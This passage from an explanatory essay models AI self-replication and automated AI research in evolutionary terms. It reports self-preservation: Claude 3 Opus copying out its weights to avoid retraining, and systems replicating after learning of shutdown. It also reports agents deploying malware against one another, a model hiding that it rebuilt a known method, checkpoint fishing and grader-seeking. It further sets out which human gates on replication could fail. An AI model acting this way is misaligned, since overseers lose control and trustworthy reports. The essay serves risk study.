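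The threshold may also move as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers and start more agents there. When agents work separately, the population grows only if each agent's chance of success is high enough to make up for losses, however many agents there are. When they cooperate, larger groups succeed more often. In one example, cooperating agents must succeed in 20% of attempts to break even. A group of 16 succeeds in 10% and dies out, while a group larger than about 463 passes 20% and grows. These parameters are illustrative, and the model doesn't establish that any real population is near such a threshold. It does mean that a laboratory can't infer from a small group's failure that a large one would fail too.

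Even when defenders remove copies faster than they replicate, a population can persist if new copies keep arriving. Suppose defenders cut the mean lifetime to 3 days, so that any existing population shrinks by about 10% a day. If 10 new copies also escape every day from systems that are allowed to run, the population settles at about 98 for as long as the escapes continue. Halving the escapes would halve the population. Cutting the mean lifetime to 2 days instead would reduce it to about 37.

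Cadotte shows that the outcome is worse when the permitted population is growing and leaks a constant fraction of its copies. In the long run, the number of unauthorised copies then grows as fast as the permitted population, even though every escaped lineage dies out. Defenders who check only whether each lineage is shrinking would conclude that containment is working.

### What the measure misses

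The equation needs a number for the trait, but many traits that people care about are hard to measure. Even studies of flattery count it in different ways. A developer could also retrain a model until it passes the flattery test, yet the model might still flatter in subtler ways. The transmission term would then show a successful correction. The average also leaves out how a trait is distributed. A population in which every system deceives people 1% of the time has the same z̄ as one in which 1% of systems do so constantly, but the second has far more variation for selection to act on.

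AI lineages also mix when hobbyists merge two models into one or developers distil a model from several teachers. Harris's model rules out merging. Frank lets a descendant be divided among several ancestors in fractions, but the choice of fractions can change the answer. Suppose a model that flatters and a model that doesn't are merged into one that flatters. The average trait goes from 0.5 to 1. If researchers assign the descendant entirely to the flattering parent, the whole change is selection. If they divide it equally between the parents, the parents have equal fitness and the whole change is transmission. Researchers should fix a rule for merges before they look at the data, because otherwise their choice of fractions could make overtaking appear or disappear in the results.

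A model trained from scratch has no obvious ancestor. Frank describes how Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the equation with a third term for such newcomers. The term's size depends on how many newcomers there are and on how far their average trait differs from the old population's.

Chance is harder to separate out. Gardner removes it by defining fitness as the average over all the ways events could have gone, but researchers see only what happened. In a small population, luck can easily outweigh an advantage. Cadotte describes a population with one copy of each of two variants, where each of the two places in the next generation goes to a descendant of a randomly drawn parent. Even with a twofold advantage, the fitter variant has a one-in-nine chance of vanishing after one generation. The few flagship models that a few laboratories choose each year are roughly this kind of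 population, so one or two launches provide little evidence about selection. Thousands of forks would give a much steadier estimate.

Finally, the equation covers one step at a time. Frank points out that projecting it further requires knowing the fitnesses in each later round. The 25-cycle calculation assumes that the 1.2-fold advantage stays constant, but a real trait's advantage may change. For instance, a flattering variant's advantage would shrink if its descendants came to flatter more than users like.

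## The steps by which an AI reproduces, and which of them humans still control

How much selection happens outside developers' control depends on who can copy an AI system. While a bacterium divides wherever it finds food, copying an AI system requires a large file, suitable chips, electricity and a reason for somebody or something to keep using the copy. People still supply most of these.

The replication loop consists of the six steps that lead from one running system to the next:

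1. Get the weights.
2. Get compute, meaning chips to run them on.
3. Install the model and start it.
4. Keep it running.
5. Modify it.
6. Be chosen again, so that the copy becomes a parent in its turn.

A gate is a step that no AI system can complete unless a person or a human institution allows it. A step that is merely difficult isn't a gate, because a better model may be able to complete it next year without permission. Open-weight models and closed frontier models have different gates. Closed frontier models are the most capable systems, and their developers keep the weights private.

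### Getting the weights

A customer of a closed model, or an agent built on one, sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, but never receives the model file. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, left closed models out of their tests for this reason. Such an agent could copy its own software to another machine, but both copies would still depend on the developer's server and would stop if the developer turned it off.

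Humans control this step by securing the file that holds the model's weights. That control fails if an intruder, an employee or the model itself gets the file out. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *RepliBench* tests, models still struggled to get past the more realistic protections. Some of a model's traits can be copied without the file, because distillation requires only the model's outputs.

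Governments can also block access to a closed model. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, describes an export restriction in June that amounted to a ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Soon afterward, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Because its weights are public, no later restriction could recall them.

The developer of an open-weight model controls access to its weights only until release. After that, getting a copy takes little work. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, had agents copy a model from one machine to another for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead, although nobody had suggested it.

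### Getting chips, and why large models stay in data centres

To run a model at a useful speed, chips have to hold its weights in their own memory. Engineers measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the individual numbers in the file. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

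*Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (Yoneda, 2026) describes running GLM-5.1, which has 754 billion parameters, on one machine with eight high-end chips. *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes splitting GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.1, across two NVIDIA DGX Station computers. The closed frontier models may be far larger. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model alone would fill 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

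Chips that share a model also have to exchange intermediate results for every piece of text they process, so they need fast connections. Few places outside data centres have dozens of well-connected chips. Any place that has them also has an owner who pays for the electricity, which makes it easier to notice a model running there without permission and shut it down.

A small model needs much less. Air and colleagues ran one with 27 billion parameters on a single A100, a data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and they note that models of this size also fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. At that price, the need to pay is hardly an obstacle, since a human sponsor could easily cover the rent and an agent with an income might be able to pay it without a sponsor.

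Identity checks are a stronger barrier. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models used computing providers' websites well but completely failed its simulated identity check. It expected later models to do much better.

Governments can also restrict access to chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Such controls limit where large numbers of chips end up, but they would do little to stop an agent that needs only one chip and can rent it in another country.

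All of these gates assume that the providers control their own machines. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which rates companies that rent out AI chips, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that the newer companies have limited cybersecurity and that rogue agents will try to take one over to run more copies. A shortage of chips offers some protection for now. According to the report, no spare chips are left, so an unauthorised copy would probably have to displace a paying customer, who would have reason to complain.

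### Installing, running and modifying a copy

Installing a model is difficult, but that difficulty doesn't give humans control over whether the model reproduces. A closed developer's engineers install its models. Anyone with a suitable machine can install an open-weight model, and AI systems increasingly can too. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with only 9 billion parameters got AI software working on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

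Keeping a copy running is a step humans can still block, because whoever controls the machine can switch it off. For a closed model, that is the developer or the data centre the developer rents from. This control may be weakest inside the company, because a model that ran extra copies of itself on its developer's chips wouldn't have to move its weights outside the company or rent computing power. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments.

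An open-weight model runs for as long as the machine's owner wants it to, or until somebody notices it if the owner doesn't know it is there. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Ten days is enough time for 240 successive copies at one an hour, but the population grows only if new copies start faster than defenders remove them.

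Only the developer can retrain a closed model, but nobody has to approve changes to an open-weight one. Air and colleagues point out that retraining can remove a model's safety training.

### Being chosen again

A copy's lineage ends if it is not copied again. For closed models, the main control at this step is the developer's release approval, and customers then influence how many copies the developer runs.

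A model's ability to replicate used to count for more in companies' decisions about whether to release it. Air and colleagues write that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger the company's stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication into a research category, so it no longer holds up a release there either. Both companies can still refuse to release a model that copies itself well.

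Users, businesses and people who make forks choose among open-weight models, which now account for a large share of use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that open models handled about a third of the text it processed in late 2025. A copy that spreads without permission can reproduce without anyone choosing it, as long as it survives long enough to make another copy.

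| Step | Who decides for a closed frontier model | Who decides for an open-weight model | What the gate consists of | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the weights | The developer, sometimes a government | The developer, once, at release | Security around the file; export rules | Theft by an intruder, an employee or the model |
| Get compute | The developer and its data centres | Anyone with enough chips or money | Ownership of chips, payment, identity checks, licences | A human sponsor, false identities, poorly secured providers, smaller models |
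| Install and start | The developer's engineers | Whoever controls the machine | Access to the machine; the rest is technical difficulty | Agents that can do the work |
| Keep running | The developer and its data centres | The owner of the machine | Electricity, payment, monitoring, the power to switch off | Hidden copies, slow detection, agents that pay their own way |
| Modify | The developer | Anyone with the file and enough chips | Control of training; no gate for open weights beyond compute | Stolen weights, or AI systems that take over training decisions |
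| Be chosen again | The developer at launch, then customers | Users, businesses and makers of forks | Release approval; no central gate for open weights | Looser release rules, or copies that spread without being chosen |

### How much of the loop AI systems could complete in 2025

RepliBench split replication into four domains: obtaining weights, replicating onto compute, obtaining resources such as money, and persisting on the new machines without coming back under human control. The AI Security Institute wrote the benchmark's 86 tasks, grouped them into 20 families, and simulated outside services such as cloud providers where it could. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given only the hardest variants.

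The score counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts will pass about half the time. That is a lenient test for an agent that has to complete many steps in a row and may get only one chance at some of them. Models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who created the benchmark, concluded that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The institute said that a model that fails some of the component tests probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine the skills they measure.

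Pan and colleagues tested the whole sequence and in the same year reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could already replicate themselves. In their first paper, in December 2024, they had reported success with two open-weight models. They count a system as replicating itself if, without human help, it creates a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device it can access. The copy must keep working if the original stops.

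Each system combined an open-weight model with the same software for planning and running commands. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but gave no detailed procedure. Each had ten trials. A trial counted as a success if both the copied model and its agent software responded to requests. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

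Ten trials can be enough to show that a system can replicate, but ten failures don't rule it out. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may also have been capable of replicating.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues gave each system a device it could reach and weights it could copy. They ran the trials on one physical server, in software containers that act like separate computers. Their systems therefore never faced the barriers that RepliBench found models least able to pass, such as identity checks and realistic protection for the weights. Pan and colleagues showed that once people remove those barriers, even a fairly small model can install and start a copy of itself.

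### Chains of copies

Air and colleagues added a step that Pan's group had left out, requiring agents to gain access to a deliberately vulnerable machine before copying a model onto it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives their results for open-weight models, which copied themselves, and for closed models, which copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because they had no access to their own.

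| Model | Working copies, excluding runs in which the model refused | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, especially as the researchers found that rewording a request could change whether a model refused. Counting them comes closer to showing how often these particular requests produced a copy. Air and colleagues' claim that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4 holds only when refusals are excluded, and the two were copying different models.

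The improvement in Claude shows how quickly a merely difficult step can become easy. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gained full access to the target machine in every run in which it didn't refuse, but usually failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6, released three months later, gained access about as often but produced five times as many working copies per run, almost entirely because it was better at copying and installing the model. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these rates are probably out of date.

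The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy produced one in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it.

That is one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the rate was 19% for the first copy in a chain, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the copies got worse. But a copy that succeeds in 6% of attempts needs about 17 attempts to replace itself, compared with three at a 33% success rate. In the wild, it would have to make those attempts before anyone removed it.

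Those attempts would also be harder outside a test environment. Each target had one easily exploited weakness and none of the defences that companies normally add, and the researchers told the agents which machine to target. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Futurism, likened many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even a medium level of monitoring could make the results look far less alarming. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suspect that the main bottleneck would be finding machines with suitable chips that an agent can reach and break into. Few servers on the internet have such chips today, so the compute gate still does much to limit replication even when nobody controls access.

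### The dispute over small devices

Zhou and Freeman looked at whether AI could do without those servers. On 12 October 2026 they warned that small models might be able to copy themselves across household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, within months. They wrote that such a population would be hard to shut down because it would have no central off switch.

Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters was too large for a single TV box priced at about $55, but it ran at 0.39 tokens per second when split across 15 of them. If a replication took 100,000 tokens of planning and commands, an assumed but modest figure for a long task, generating them at that speed would take about three days.

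Zhou and Freeman ran the copying test on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the full cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when linking them.

Five trials leave a lot of uncertainty, since a system that succeeds half the time would do at least this well in about 19% of such experiments. The trials' design is a larger problem than their number. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits that Zhou and Freeman themselves state. The imitation devices required no login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the copying ran on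 a separate server.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He objected that the researchers used their own software to launch the programs, told the programs to spread, and left the machines unprotected. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections.

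Kurtzer is right about self-replication, at least by the definition that Pan and colleagues use. The software that GLM-5.2 installed on the devices couldn't do what GLM-5.2 did, and turning off the separate server would have ended the spread. He is also right that the trials didn't test whether a model could get into a protected device. His objection that GLM-5.2 was told to spread is weaker, because researchers who want to measure an ability have to ask for it, as Air and colleagues also did.

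The trials support the claim that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 can plan and carry out the whole sequence when access is easy. Anthropic's warning depends on small models reaching the same level. Zhou and Freeman expect this by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate, though they call the date a rough estimate. A small model that reached this level would still have to run on the devices it infected, get into protected ones and avoid removal, and no part of the experiment tested all three together.

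The threat would also be slow and weak at first. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that each copy would take a day or more. They compared such a population with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes. Together, those devices would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common data-centre chip. Palisade's largest Qwen model needed two H100s, so the network would have enough computing power for roughly 20 copies of it, before counting the delays from splitting each copy among roughly 100,000 devices.

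Internet providers could spot a model copying itself between household devices, because a copy is a large file and TV boxes in different homes don't normally send each other large files. In a data centre such transfers are routine, so they would stand out less. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless advised people to make their systems harder to infect and also to prepare for a world in which self-copying programs "are here to stay".

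### Ability and tendency

An AI system that can copy itself may never try to. Air and colleagues measured only the ability to replicate, and they cite the AI Security Institute's finding that no model attempted to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations from 2023 to 2025. Success on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% over that period.

Other researchers have induced such attempts by giving the system a reason to copy itself. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus learned from its training documents that the company would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being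 told to. These cases show that the tendency can appear under pressure, but not how often such pressure arises in ordinary use.

Reports of "self-replicating" AI sometimes describe something other than an AI copying itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* covers an experiment in which Anthropic gave three Claude agents conflicting goals for the same piece of software, and the agents released self-copying programs against one another. These programs were ordinary malicious code and did not copy Claude, so the experiment is evidence about how agents behave in a conflict rather than about AI reproduction.

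People can also tell a model to replicate when it has no tendency to do so itself. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting alone. A criminal could instruct an open-weight model to spread and pay for the first machine. Once the copies no longer needed that person, whether a human or the model had given the original instruction would make little difference to their spread.

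Even a rare tendency to self-copy could matter if the copies inherited it. Suppose one variant in a thousand copies itself whenever it can and the other 999 never do. Average test results across the variants would show almost no self-copying, but every unauthorised copy would descend from that one variant.

### Copying and evolution

The chain from Canada to India had heredity, since every copy carried the same weights and passed on the same instruction. But the copies didn't vary in any trait that mattered, and each generation had only one copy, so selection could not occur. Copying errors produced mutants among the RNA molecules in Lewontin's review, but they would produce hardly any in a lineage of identical models, because computers copy files almost perfectly.

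The dispute between Müller and Boudry is partly about how many generations a lineage can survive without human help. Air and colleagues observed at least three such generations against easy targets. None of these studies had agents retrain the model they copied. The closest thing to an inherited change came in Anthropic's tests, where small models left notes that helped later copies with installation.

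Selection could start without any retraining, however, because people have already supplied the variation. Thousands of forks of open-weight models exist, and they differ in size, skill and how readily they refuse requests. If several could spread without permission, the ones that copied themselves fastest and avoided removal longest would become more common, even if every copy were identical to its parent. Modification would matter later, when the existing differences had run out and further adaptation required new ones.

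## Automated AI research and the shrinking human share of choices

Developers control almost every gate for their closed models, but AI systems now do much of the work behind the developers' decisions. A company can therefore keep full control of a model while its staff personally make fewer of the choices that shape it.

### Who makes each choice in building a model

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one. Six choices matter most for a model's traits:

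- People still choose the research question. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.
- People choose most methods, but AI writes most of the code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, which credits Claude with a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software.
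- AI systems help to produce the training data. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, list the creation of datasets among the tasks that AI can already perform.
- AI systems do part of the scoring. AI judges grade answers during training, and in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark writes that people at leading laboratories increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code.
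- Agents can decide which candidate to keep in small experiments. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tries changes to a training program and keeps those that improve a score. People still choose among finished models, though they rely heavily on automated tests.
- People decide whether to release the model.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, according to a company blog post cited by Fortune (2026). In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark says that each version of Claude could soon come from the version before it.

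### How much faster the work is going

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In Bot Mutiny's summary, METR concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. That measurement shows improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

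Readers have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. The company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put its central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier risk report and accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate, partly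 because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

If overall progress has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up by much more, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. In a simple model where those two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

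Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. This is weak support, because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys, as METR's May review points out. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

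Even by the lower estimates, each decision gets less human attention. A researcher who produces ten times as much in the same hours can spend only a tenth as long on each result. If Anthropic's reviewers still read as many lines a day as before, they now read at most one line in eight.

### What AI researchers still can't do

Owen and Bye tested whether an AI could complete a whole research project. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked them for a new technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with SDPO, a technique recently published by human researchers that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

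By a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once the researchers accounted for the slowdown. Even this improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol copied. Fable's technique didn't work, and its gain was 2% of SDPO's, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so both still had trouble implementing a known idea.

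In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

Three research questions are a small sample. SDPO was also a demanding target, because the evaluators chose a method they already knew to work, and many human projects fail too. The tests also used publicly available models, while laboratories have stronger ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include its unreleased models.

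Newer evidence is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

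These results are compatible with METR's doubling. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents do well where success is easy to verify. Much of the work of improving a model meets that condition. People can supply the question while agents run far more experiments than people could. This speeds up research but also produces more candidates than anyone can examine.

### Choosing by score when reviewers run short

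If agents produce 10,000 variants of a model and a person needs an hour to examine each one, a full review would take about five working years. The developer will probably rank the variants by an automatic score instead, and the score will sometimes be wrong.

Let each variant's score be its true quality plus an error, where the two are independent, follow a normal distribution, and have the same spread, a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the developer keeps the variant with the highest score, the winner's expected score depends on how many candidates there were:

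- The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's score is 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2.
- The highest of 10,000 draws lies 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is 3.85 × 1.41 = 5.4.

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of a winning score. Error therefore adds about 1.1 standard deviations to the best score among 10 candidates and about 2.7 to the best among 10,000.

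The winner's true quality also rises, from 1.1 to 2.7 standard deviations above average, so a wider search finds better models. It may also do damage, depending on what the error consists of.

Some error comes from luck. Both models in Owen and Bye's study reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good result, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the improvements Karpathy's agents kept included changes of random seed, the number that determines a program's chance events. This kind of luck wastes money but has little other effect, because the apparent improvement disappears when somebody repeats the test.

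Other errors are consistent and can shape a lineage. If a judge always overrates a confident tone, repeating the test gives the same inflated score. If that preference were the only source of error, the best of 10,000 candidates would on average be 2.7 standard deviations more confident in tone than a typical one. If the developer then built the next 10,000 variants from the winner, with as much variation as before, the next winner would add about another 2.7, even though nobody had decided to make the models sound more confident.

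The developer wrote the score and launched the winner, so a simple split between developers' choices and everyone else's would count all the winner's copies as the developer's choice, including those that result from the score's mistakes. To find out how much of the selection was intended, people would need to examine a random sample of candidates as well as the winners. Looking only at the winners would mislead them, because candidates with large scoring errors in their favor are the most likely to win.

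Scores can also carry traits that seem unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's unrelated preferences passed through its scores alone to the model it was scoring. In one experiment, a judge that favoured either sloths or lemurs scored answers made of numbers. The scored model's preference moved towards the judge's in all eight pairs of runs with one version of the reward, and in six of eight with another. The shifts were small, but a person reading the answers would have had little reason to suspect them.

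### Traits that rise with the reward

Even when people choose every candidate themselves, training can strengthen traits they didn't ask for. When the population is made up of models, a training run counts as development. But researchers can also treat the answers a model writes during the run as a population, with the reward as their fitness.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation in this way. Its simplest experiment uses GRPO to train a small table of probabilities instead of a language model. In GRPO, a model tries several answers to each prompt and then shifts towards those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, but the researchers made a separate trait more or less common among high-quality answers. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation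 was negative, and the covariance between trait and reward closely tracked the change.

OpenAI's goblins spread this way among answers in a playful style. The experiment also showed that a trait cannot spread if it appears in none of the answers, however strongly it would correlate with the reward.

A trait that appears in very few answers hardly grows either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, gives an equation for the speed:

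dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

- π is the share of answers that show the behaviour.
- L is the logarithm of the behaviour's odds.
- g is the advantage in reward of answers with the behaviour over answers without it.
- κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

π(1 − π) is 0.25 at a share of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, so with the same advantage the log odds grow about 25 times more slowly at 1%. A behaviour that is already common when reinforcement learning starts therefore has a large head start, a dynamic that Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer". When whole models are copied instead, a constant advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor whether a trait is rare or common.

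One trait that could grow in this way is a tendency to work out what the grader favors and supply it. This tendency is hard to detect because graders usually favor what users want. If a model learns that its grader favors one style of code and starts to use it, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might assume that users like that style too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader favored one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference the models followed.

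They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is only one run, and safety training might have changed the result, but it is direct evidence that a developer's own training can strengthen a loyalty the developer doesn't want.

Developers vary training tasks so that models learn general skills, but this variety may also strengthen a habit of looking for what the grader rewards. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 training steps, a trick that works on only one task can earn reward 1,000 times if every step uses that task, but only 10 times if the steps cover 100 tasks equally. The habit can earn reward 1,000 times in either case.

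### What developers still control

Developers write the score that all this selection depends on, and they can change it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives some evidence that they can predict the effects of a change. It fits the learning constant on a single run and then predicts how much each part of the reward will improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between prediction and result. It also predicts how changes to the reward will suppress misbehaviour. A developer with a tool like this could find an unwanted behaviour before the expensive part of training and make it rarer. By the Beam equation, cutting a behaviour's starting share from 10% to 1% slows its initial growth about ninefold. But the forecast covers only behaviours that somebody has thought to measure.

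Better automatic checking would help a lot. In the example with 10,000 variants, halving the spread of the error cuts the winner's error by about two-thirds, from 2.7 to about 0.9, and raises its true quality from 2.7 to about 3.4. A few hours of human review would also help a lot. If people examine only the ten highest-scoring variants and can recognise true quality, the variant they choose will average about 3.5 in quality and 1.4 in error. Automatic checkers could also read every variant and every line of code, which people could never do. Humans might then have more control over the outcome even while making a smaller share of the choices.

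This works only if the checkers' errors differ from the score's. A checker built from the same model as the judge may overrate the same confident tone, and adding more copies of it would not help. Write-ups can also omit what a checker needs to know. In Owen and Bye's study, Sol's didn't mention its reruns and Fable's mentioned them only in passing, so people had to go through the work themselves to find out what had happened.

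Developers also decide how to split computing between checking and making models more capable, and outsiders can't easily see that split. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

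## Agents that create subagents and train their successors

People still decide whether to release a new model, even when AI systems do most of the research behind it, but nobody makes a similar decision when an agent starts a subagent, which is another agent that handles part of its task. A coding agent might start five subagents to search different parts of a program, collect their reports and shut them down, all within a few minutes. Starting a subagent mostly doesn't count as reproduction. If it did, AI generations would already be passing faster than anyone could review them. Some of the other ways agents create agents do come close to reproduction.

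### When making an agent counts as reproduction

Selection can build up a trait over generations only if new agents resemble their makers and can leave descendants of their own. Subagents often resemble their makers because both run on the same weights, but they usually stop when the task ends and leave nothing behind. An agent can also start a copy of itself that keeps its notes, rewrite its own code, or help train a new model.

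| New agent | What it inherits | Whether it can leave descendants | Who decides whether it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
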